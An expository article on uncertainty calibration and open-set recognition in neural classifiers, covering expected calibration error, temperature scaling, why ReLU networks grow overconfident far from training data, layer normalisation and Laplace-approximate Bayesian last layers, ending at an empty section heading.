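# Uncertainty calibration far from the training data, and open-set recognition

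## When is a classifier's confidence right?

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs or documents, into a fixed list of classes. For every input, it gives each class a probability. Uncertainty calibration concerns how far people can trust those probabilities. Open-set recognition is the related task of correctly classifying inputs from known classes (those present in training) while rejecting inputs from unknown classes, which first appear at test time. One difficulty in both subjects is that the list has no entry for "none of these". A network trained only on cats and dogs splits all its probability between those two classes, even when the photograph shows an aeroplane.

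People use a classifier's confidence to make decisions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a diagnosis network that passes a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low. This works only if the network's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, one per class, which researchers call logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive probabilities that sum to one:

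$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so 102, 101 and 100 give the same result. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to about 0.87. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes many confident mistakes to the fast-growing exponential, since a small addition to a logit can change the probabilities a lot.

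Confidence is the largest of the $K$ probabilities. It can never fall below $1/K$, the value it takes when the probabilities are uniform.

### Calibration and its error

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Formally, if $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, perfect calibration means

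$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

A single prediction is either right or wrong, so it cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that calibration is a property of a whole dataset of predictions, and that a model well calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is the calculation for 1,000 invented predictions:

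| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.088. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is 95% confident and 85% accurate.

A classifier can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. The invented classifier is right on 769 of the 1,000 inputs, so if it gave every prediction a confidence of 0.769, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence would be useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes this weakness and also reports the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true answer. The expected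 Brier score is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

### Temperature scaling

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that accurate, deep image classifiers were badly overconfident. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their explanation starts from the training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower that loss by making its probabilities more extreme. Its accuracy on new images may even improve a little while its probabilities get worse.

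Their remedy was temperature scaling, which leaves the trained network unchanged and divides every logit by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. For example, at $T = 2$ the logits 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.51 instead of 0.67. The chosen $T$ is the one that minimises the loss on labelled data held out from training. Dividing by $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. On the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and it beat more flexible corrections on most of the image datasets.

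Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe temperature scaling as the most popular way to calibrate a classifier, and prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the logits that leaves every predicted class unchanged. They also warn that if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out data, perhaps because there are too few examples, the fit pushes the temperature towards 0 and the confidence towards 1.

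Guo and colleagues' calibration method has held up better than their finding that modern networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models are underconfident on familiar data. The method also assumes, as Guo and colleagues stated, that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. That covers rather different situations, and for a classifier of cats and dogs it helps to keep three apart:

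- Covariate shift: the input looks different but its correct label is still on the list, as with a blurred photograph or a pencil drawing of a dog.
- An unknown class that resembles a known one, such as a wolf.
- An input unlike any class, such as an aeroplane or random static.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use the standard terms near OOD for inputs like the wolf and far OOD for inputs like the aeroplane, and group both as semantic shift. Far inputs are not always easy to detect, because an input that looks far to a person may not be far for the network. Li and colleagues point out that an aeroplane may share whichever features the network uses to separate cats from dogs. Valdenegro-Toro's claim that far inputs are very easy to detect is therefore too optimistic as a general rule.

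Under covariate shift, a correct answer still exists, so calibration still makes sense, and confidence should ideally fall as much as accuracy does. A temperature fitted on clean data does not achieve this. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of distortion at five strengths to test images and found that the ECE of temperature-scaled networks started low but rose sharply as the distortion grew. Newer models can fail in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite imagery and found that, under heavy simulated cloud, those pretrained on such imagery had a mean ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it.

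*Beyond Overconfidence* reports the opposite trend for its image models, whose ECE fell as corruption increased. The models were initially underconfident, and corruption lowered their accuracy closer to their confidence. The better calibration helps users of those models, but it is a weaker assurance than confidence that tracks accuracy, because it comes from two errors partly cancelling.

### Why unknown classes break calibration

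Unknown classes cause a different problem. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, all with confidence 0.9, and 200 of the inputs come from unknown classes. If it is perfectly calibrated on the other 800, about 720 of those predictions are right. All 200 predictions on unknown classes are wrong, since the correct label is not on the classifier's list. Overall accuracy is therefore about 72%, against a confidence of 90%.

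Refitting the temperature until the confidence is 0.72 would make the classifier underconfident on the 800 known inputs, where it is right 90% of the time. The refit would also work for only one mixture of known and unknown inputs, and nobody knows the proportion in advance. If half the inputs came from unknown classes, accuracy would be 45%.

Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, measured the effect on real images. They trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs. They then tested it on all ten classes and treated low-confidence predictions as "unknown". Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.346 to 0.230, compared with a reduction from 0.069 to 0.011 when all ten classes were present in training. On photographs of house numbers, it reduced the open-set ECE only from 0.220 to 0.204.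 The networks were small by today's standards, but the arithmetic behind the gap does not depend on network size.

Researchers therefore apply two other standards to inputs from unknown classes. One is near-uniform confidence, meaning that every class should get a probability close to $1/K$. Ovadia and colleagues set this standard when they looked for high-entropy predictions (ones with widely spread probabilities) on images from an entirely different dataset. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.1 on such an input is still 0.1 too high, because none of the classes is correct, but a confidence of 0.9 would be a much larger error.

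The other is rejection, where the system declines to classify the input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), takes this approach to inputs from new classes, and open-set recognition makes it part of the task. In the example above, rejecting exactly the 200 unknown inputs would bring accuracy on the rest back to 90%. Rejecting only half of them would leave 720 right out of 900, or 80%. The system would need a score other than confidence to identify the unknown inputs, because all 1,000 predictions have the same confidence.

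Neither demand applies directly to covariate shift. For example, a system that rejects every pencil drawing of a dog discards predictions that may well be right.

### Measuring the separation

To reject unfamiliar inputs, a classifier needs a score that tends to be higher for known inputs and a threshold below which it rejects. The simplest such score is the classifier's confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline for later methods.

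The most common measure of a score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Its area equals the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a random score and 1 for a perfect one.

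FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported it alongside AUROC, and the two can lead to very different judgments of the same detector. Suppose 90 of 100 known inputs score higher than every unfamiliar input and the other 10 score lower than every unfamiliar input. The AUROC is 0.90, which looks respectable. But to accept 95 known inputs, the threshold must drop below the scores of all the unfamiliar inputs, so FPR95 is 100%.

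Mean maximum confidence is the average confidence over a set of unfamiliar inputs. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on the size of the probabilities, and its ideal value is near $1/K$.

The difference matters because a badly calibrated classifier can still have a high AUROC. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting the errors of language models, points out that any transformation that keeps the scores in order leaves AUROC unchanged. For instance, moving every confidence halfway to 1 turns 0.6 into 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.95, which changes the calibration but not the AUROC.

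Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show that a classifier's confidence can separate real inputs from noise well and still be far too high on the noise. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. With uniform noise, the AUROC was 99%, close to perfect, but the mean confidence on the noise was 83%. With Gaussian noise, the AUROC was 90% and the mean confidence 91%. A sensible confidence would have been near 10%, as there are ten digits. The AUROC was high only because the classifier gave real digits even higher confidence.

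Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee a good AUROC either. A classifier with confidence $1/K$ on every input, familiar or not, has an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC also does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which is what reduced 90% to 72% above. A user cannot determine from any of these three measures how often an accepted prediction will be right.

### Prior, posterior and two kinds of uncertainty

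Ordinary training produces one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well, but they may give different predictions for an input unlike that data. Bayesian methods are designed to take all of these settings into account.

They begin with a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ before any data come in. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well a given setting accounts for the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

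$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}$$

To classify a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a real network, so practitioners draw several weight settings from the posterior, or an approximation to it, and average their predictions.

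The average can be uncertain for two reasons. Suppose it gives 0.5 to "cat" and 0.5 to "dog". Every network in the posterior may give 0.5 to each because the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data and which more data cannot remove. Alternatively, half the networks may give "cat" 0.99 and the other half may give "dog" 0.99. This is mostly epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right, and more training data could resolve it.

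A common measure of the epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. This difference is zero for the blurred photograph and $0.69 - 0.06 = 0.63$ (in natural-logarithm units) for the networks that disagree, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimating epistemic uncertainty and detecting unfamiliar inputs are different tasks. Measures like the one above estimate how much worse a prediction is than the best possible prediction for that input. The ideal OOD detector compares how likely the input is under the unfamiliar distribution and under the training distribution, without using class labels. Paplhám and colleagues ranked uncertainty methods by each criterion on images with labels from many people, and the two rankings were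 largely different. Nearly every network in the posterior can give the same confident label to an input far from the training data, and averaging their predictions then barely lowers the confidence.

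## Why do networks grow more confident far from their training data?

In a large family of networks, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings confidence close to 1. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof relies on the ReLU's simple shape and on softmax, and requires almost no assumptions about how the network was trained.

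### One affine function per region

Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off. Once one fixes which units are on, every layer just multiplies its input by a matrix and adds constants. A chain of such steps collapses into a single step of the same kind, an affine function. So for all inputs that produce the same on/off pattern, the vector of logits is

$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

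where the matrix $V$ has one row per class and the vector $a$ has one offset per class.

A different pattern gives a different $V$ and $a$. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, with one affine function on each. The regions have flat sides and are convex, meaning that a region containing two points also contains the straight line between them. This description covers many image classifiers, because convolutions, average pooling and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) are also affine, and max pooling is affine on each of finitely many regions.

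### Following a ray outwards

For an input $x$ and a growing number $\alpha$, the points $\alpha x$ form a ray from the origin. Each region is convex, so if it contains two points on the ray, it also contains everything between them. The ray therefore cannot return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$. The offset stays fixed while the first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Let $k^*$ be the class whose logit has the steepest slope, $\langle v_{k^*}, x \rangle$. Its lead over another class $j$ is

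$$g_j(\alpha) = \alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_j, x \rangle + a_{k^*} - a_j,$$

which grows linearly without limit. Softmax turns these leads into a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k^*} e^{-g_j(\alpha)}}.$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

The theorem's one condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical within any region. Two classes with the same row would have the same slope, so the gap between their logits would stop growing. If they were also the two leading classes, confidence could settle at one half, for example. When all rows differ, ties for the steepest slope occur only in exceptional directions, which is why the theorem holds for "almost any" input. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking it, unless the network's output in that region is constant.

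The winning class is the one with the steepest slope in the last region, which may contain no training data, so the input need not resemble that class.

### A worked example

Suppose a network separates cats from dogs using a single measurement $x$, and every animal in the training data has $x$ between −3 and 3. The network has learned a gap of $0.5x$ between the "dog" logit and the "cat" logit. Its confidence in "dog" is then $1/(1 + e^{-0.5x})$. The last column of the table shows the effect of temperature scaling with $T = 2$, which halves the gap.

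| $x$ | Logit gap | Confidence | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 20 | 10 | above 99.99% | 99.3% |
| 40 | 20 | above 99.99% | above 99.99% |

The training data may well support a confidence of 73% at $x = 2$, but nothing supports a confidence above 99.99% at $x = 20$, almost seven times as far out as any animal in the data. A temperature of 2 doubles the distance needed to reach a given confidence, and a temperature of 100 would multiply it by 100. Hein and colleagues point out that no fixed temperature changes the limit. Rejecting low-confidence predictions does not help either, since confidence on these inputs is high.

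### How far is far?

The theorem does not specify how large $\alpha$ must be, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They generated images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest multiplier $\alpha$ that gave a confidence of 99.9%. They then projected the multiplied images back to valid pixel values, between 0 and 1, and counted how many still had a confidence above 95%.

| Training data | Median multiplier for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% after projection |
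|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

These distances are short. For the digit classifier, making the noise 50% brighter was typically enough.

The last column matters more in practice, because an image file cannot hold pixel values above 1. Projection sets those values to 1. At a multiplier of 8.1, this changes about seven in eight values and leaves a mostly white image with darker specks. The theorem does not cover such images, but the classifiers were confident on nearly all of them. The same paper's training methods, CEDA and ACET, reduce confidence on noise, but the theorem still applies to a ReLU network trained with them.

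### Networks that become unsure far away

Softmax alone does not cause the problem. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Here $\alpha_{kl}$ is the height of the bump that training point $l$ contributes to class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the bumps fall off. Far from all the training points, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and softmax gives near-uniform probabilities.

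The paper also gives a distance at which this is guaranteed. Let $r$ be the distance from the input to the nearest training point, and let $A$ be the largest value, over all pairs of classes, of the summed absolute differences between their bump heights. Every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log \frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}.$$

This holds because no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, which the condition limits to at most $\log(1 + K\epsilon)$. With $K = 10$ classes, $\gamma = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, confidence is at most 0.11 for every input at a distance of 2.64 or more. Raising $A$ to 10,000 only increases that distance to 3.40, because $A$ appears inside a logarithm.

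The guarantee depends on distance in the input space, so it does not cover an unknown class whose images lie close to the training images.

### Images have a limited range

Hein and colleagues acknowledged that their theorem does not directly apply to images because it needs an unbounded input space. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) added in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that images, text and audio have bounded ranges, so a training point cannot be moved outwards indefinitely to make an outlier, as it can in a two-dimensional plot. It is also unclear whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar. They use "far" to mean an unfamiliar kind of image with ordinary pixel values.

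On such images, confidence often falls. Pearce and colleagues explain this through the features, the numbers that the last layer receives and turns into logits. Ignoring offsets, a logit is the product of three things: the length of the feature vector $h$, the length of the class's weight vector $w_k$, and the cosine of the angle between them:

$$z_k = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

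A deep network learns to detect patterns that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns, or odd combinations of them, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and to point less clearly towards any class. Shortening the feature vector has the same effect on softmax as raising the temperature.

To test this idea, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable traces of the digits.

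*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar trend on eight image and text datasets. The more easily a separate model could tell the test inputs from the training inputs, the closer the network's predictions came to the best constant prediction, the one it would make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, which is uniform when the classes are equally common. Kang and colleagues traced the trend to features that fall partly outside the directions the trained weights respond to, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant offsets dominate the output.

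This is consistent with the ReLU theorem, because Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, while the theorem describes inputs whose length grows without limit. Making an image much brighter lengthens its feature vector, whereas replacing it with an unfamiliar image of similar brightness tends to shorten the vector.

The trend also has exceptions. Kang and colleagues found longer features and more extreme predictions on adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to mislead a network. A model that estimates age from faces also moved away from its constant prediction when they added speckled noise, predicting higher ages as the noise increased. They suggest it may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

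### Why a drop in confidence may be too small

Shorter feature vectors do not guarantee sensible confidence. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) measured the feature vectors of ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. Far out-of-distribution images had feature vectors 76% as long as those of training images. Their cosine similarity to the nearest class average was 0.70, compared with 0.96 for training images.

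A rough calculation suggests that confidence may fall only slightly. Suppose the top class for a known image has a logit 10 higher than each of the nine other classes, which gives a confidence of 99.96%. If that lead shrinks in proportion to both the length and the cosine, it falls to about 5.5, and confidence is still 97%.

Measured average confidence is lower than this but still far too high. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on photographs of house numbers, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10 test images.

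Features do not always shrink for unfamiliar images. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) also found house numbers closer to the origin of feature space than CIFAR-10 images. But in *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied 44 models trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet and report that the pattern of shorter features is not a general rule. They attribute earlier findings of it mostly to simple networks and very long training. In one strong ImageNet model, feature lengths varied widely even among training images of the same class.

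Pearce and colleagues also estimated how much of the problem comes from extrapolation, in which unfamiliar images produce features in regions where softmax is at least as confident as it is on known images. They trained a ResNet-18 network on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. Softmax-based scores had a mean AUROC of 88.4%. Replacing softmax with an estimate of how common each feature vector was among the training images raised the AUROC to 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point gain to extrapolation, together with ambiguous training images for which low confidence is appropriate.

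They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to overlap, where an unfamiliar image and a known one have nearly the same features. No score computed from those features can tell such images apart. The figure may be somewhat too high, since any flaw in the density estimate also counts as overlap. Even so, extrapolation seems to be the smaller part of the problem on ordinary images, although it is what the theorem and most two-dimensional plots illustrate.

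Overlap also depends on what the network has learned. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, softmax confidence alone reached a mean AUROC of 99.0%. That experiment used different datasets, such as satellite images, flowers and pets, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

### Networks that normalise their features

Many current models, including transformers, also use layer normalisation, which guards against growing logits. It subtracts the mean of an input's features from each feature and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each feature by a learned number and adds another. After the division, a vector of $d$ features has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, however large it was before. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer with such a step just before its output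 layer has bounded outputs for every input. The same holds for RMSNorm, a common variant.

The logits of such a network are bounded, so its confidence cannot tend to 1. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) draw this conclusion for layer normalisation in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, but warn that batch normalisation does not give the same protection. At test time, batch normalisation usually rescales features with averages stored during training. This is another affine step, so the proof of Hein and colleagues still applies.

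Rashid and colleagues also tested ordinary convolutional networks on noise multiplied by 10,000. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, the networks trained without a safeguard accepted at least 99.4% of this noise on all five datasets. They accepted fewer of the more realistic unfamiliar inputs, from 11% for the digit classifier to 77% for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

Replacing ReLU with a smoother function does not provide the same protection as layer normalisation. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, note that GELU, a smooth alternative, behaves much like ReLU for large inputs. In the infinitely wide networks they studied, which were trained to predict numbers, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit if there is no layer normalisation. A single normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps the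 expected output bounded for any training set. In their experiments with small networks, outputs continued in a straight line beyond the data without this step, but soon levelled off with it.

The guarantee applies to the average over random starting weights. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that no single bound holds for all the weight settings that minimise the training loss, so how high the outputs can go depends on how training proceeds.

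A bounded logit gap still allows very high confidence. If the largest possible gap is 10 and there are ten classes, confidence can reach 99.96%. A normalised network also doesn't become less confident as the input moves away from the training data. Suppose that, far along a ray, the features before the final normalisation are $\alpha u + b$, with $u$ and $b$ fixed. As $\alpha$ grows, $b$ becomes negligible and dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\alpha$, so the normalised features approach those of $u$ alone. Confidence then settles at a value that depends only on the direction of the ray and, with $K$ classes, could be close to $1/K$ or close to 1.

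Some attention networks nearly ignore the scale of their input. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found that a small network of normalised attention layers easily learned to give the same answer when its input was multiplied by a constant. In a full transformer, skip connections disturb this invariance, though the trained model partly compensated by making its attention outputs larger than the signal that bypassed them. If such a network is confident on an image of noise, brightening the noise should neither raise nor lower its confidence much.

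Layer normalisation therefore removes the strongest form of the problem, but confidence can still stay well above uniform however far an input moves from the training data, which researchers call asymptotic overconfidence. It is less clear how often this happens in large transformer classifiers, because Rashid and colleagues tested far-away inputs on convolutional networks, and Ziomek and colleagues studied the prediction of numbers rather than classes.

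Normalisation also limits one of the two ways in which unfamiliar images lower confidence. If the last step gives all feature vectors nearly the same length, only their direction can reduce the logit gaps. Direction alone may still produce a downward trend in confidence, and Kang and colleagues found one in small networks with layer normalisation. But unfamiliar images can still overlap with a known class, and one whose features point towards that class gets its high confidence.

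*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard models still make a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly unfamiliar images. These images have valid pixel values, so neither limiting the input range nor limiting the logits is enough to prevent the errors.

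## How far does a Gaussian approximate posterior fix this?

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that replacing a two-class ReLU network's single setting of weights with a Gaussian distribution makes its confidence tend to a constant below 100% as the input moves away from the training data. That constant can be anywhere between 50% and 100%, depending on how wide the Gaussian is.

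### Averaging over an uncertain logit gap

With two classes, the network's prediction depends only on $a$, the first logit minus the second. The network gives the first class a probability of $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$, the logistic function. Suppose uncertainty in the weights gives $a$ a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The Bayesian prediction is then the average of $\sigma(a)$ over that Gaussian, an integral with no closed form.

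The probit approximation gets around this by swapping the logistic curve for a very similar one, the cumulative distribution function $\Phi$ of the standard Gaussian, whose average over a Gaussian does have an exact formula. The two curves need to be on the same scale first. As *MALIBO* (2023) explains, $\Phi(\lambda a)$ has the same slope as $\sigma(a)$ at zero when $\lambda^2 = \pi/8$. The average of $\Phi(\lambda a)$ is $\Phi\big(m/\sqrt{8/\pi + v}\big)$, and converting back to the logistic function gives

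$$p \approx \sigma(z), \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}.$$

For example, a gap of 4 with no uncertainty gives a confidence of 98%. With a variance of 16, the confidence is 81%.

The formula resembles temperature scaling with temperature $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, except that each input gets its own temperature, which is higher when uncertainty about the weights makes its logit gap more uncertain. As with ordinary temperature scaling, $z$ has the same sign as $m$, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change.

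### Why confidence levels off below one

Let $\phi(x)$ be the input features of the last layer, and let the logit gap be $w^\top \phi(x)$, where the weights $w$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The gap then has mean $\mu^\top \phi(x)$ and variance $\phi(x)^\top \Sigma \phi(x)$.

Far enough along a ray, a ReLU network is affine, so its features have the form $\phi(\alpha x) = \alpha u + c$ with $u$ and $c$ fixed. For large $\alpha$, the mean gap is about $\alpha\, \mu^\top u$ and its standard deviation about $\alpha \sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}$. Both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ cancels:

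$$|z(\alpha x)| \to \frac{|\mu^\top u|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\, u^\top \Sigma u}}.$$

With a Gaussian approximate posterior, the temperature grows linearly with distance from the training data, at the same rate as the logit gap, so confidence levels off, whereas a fixed temperature only delays its rise to 100%.

The table gives the confidence, under the probit approximation, of a network with a single uncertain weight of mean 2. The network's logit gap is that weight times the input $x$.

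| $x$ | No uncertainty | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 72% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 94% | 74% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 96% | 74% |
| Limit | 100% | 96% | 74% |

These limits arise because, far from the data, nearly every network drawn from the posterior gives one class a probability close to 1. Networks with a positive weight predict the first class and those with a negative weight predict the second, so the average prediction is the share of networks that predict the first class. That share is 97.7% with a standard deviation of 1 and 74.8% with a standard deviation of 3. (The probit approximation gives slightly lower values because of its last step.) A Gaussian posterior therefore does little to reduce confidence when most of its networks predict the same class, even if there is no training data near the input.

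The Gaussian caps confidence, but in the table confidence still rises with distance up to that limit. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, in networks without constant offsets, this happens along every ray once the ray enters its last affine region.

For a whole layer of weights, the theorem gives one bound that holds in every direction:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \sigma(|z(\alpha x)|) \leq \sigma\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\, \lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

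where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance that the weights have in any direction. The bound is below 1 but may be useless in practice. If $\lVert \mu \rVert$ is 2 and the smallest standard deviation is 0.1, the bound exceeds 99.99%.

### The Laplace approximation

The theorem holds for any Gaussian with some spread in every direction, even one not derived from Bayes' rule. Kristiadi and colleagues tried a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, and confidence far from the data stayed below 1. But near the training data, confidence no longer reflected where the data lay. A useful Gaussian has to be narrow in the directions where the data determine the weights and wide in the others.

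The Laplace approximation constructs such a Gaussian from a network that someone has already trained. It takes the trained weights as the mean and measures how sharply the training loss curves around them. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data determine that weight well, so its variance should be small. If the loss hardly changes, the weight could take many values. With $H$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over the training examples, and $\sigma_0^2$ as the variance of the prior, the covariance is

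$$\Sigma = \left(H + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} I\right)^{-1}.$$

Raising the prior variance widens the Gaussian and lowers confidence, but only up to a limit set by the curvature. Suppose the single weight above has a curvature of 0.1. A prior variance of 1.1 gives the standard deviation of 1 in the table, and a prior variance of 90 gives the standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 3.2, however large the prior variance, so confidence far from the data cannot fall below 73%. The curvature also grows with more training examples, which narrows the posterior further.

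### Why the last layer is enough

The argument above assumes uncertainty only in the last layer's weights. The earlier layers can stay fixed because their features grow with distance and multiply the uncertainty in those weights. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar limit when all the weights are uncertain, using a linear approximation of how the output depends on the weights. Treating all the weights as uncertain takes more computation, though, and isn't necessary to cap the confidence.

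Using a posterior over only the last layer's weights takes much less computation than using one over every layer's. ResNet-152, a large image network, passes 2,048 features to its last layer, so with two classes the method requires inverting only one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. On CIFAR-10, fitting the last-layer posterior took 23 seconds, and predicting the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the plain network. When Kristiadi and colleagues used a posterior over every layer's weights, prediction took 100 to 151 seconds.

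With more than two classes, the average prediction again has no simple exact formula. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) attributes this to softmax's second step. The exponential of a Gaussian logit with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ has an average of exactly $e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$, but softmax then divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which is also random. In their main experiments with more than two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues averaged the predictions from 100 samples of the last-layer posterior. Their theorem covers only two classes, so these experiments also tested whether its conclusion holds for more.

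### Scaled noise and ordinary unfamiliar images

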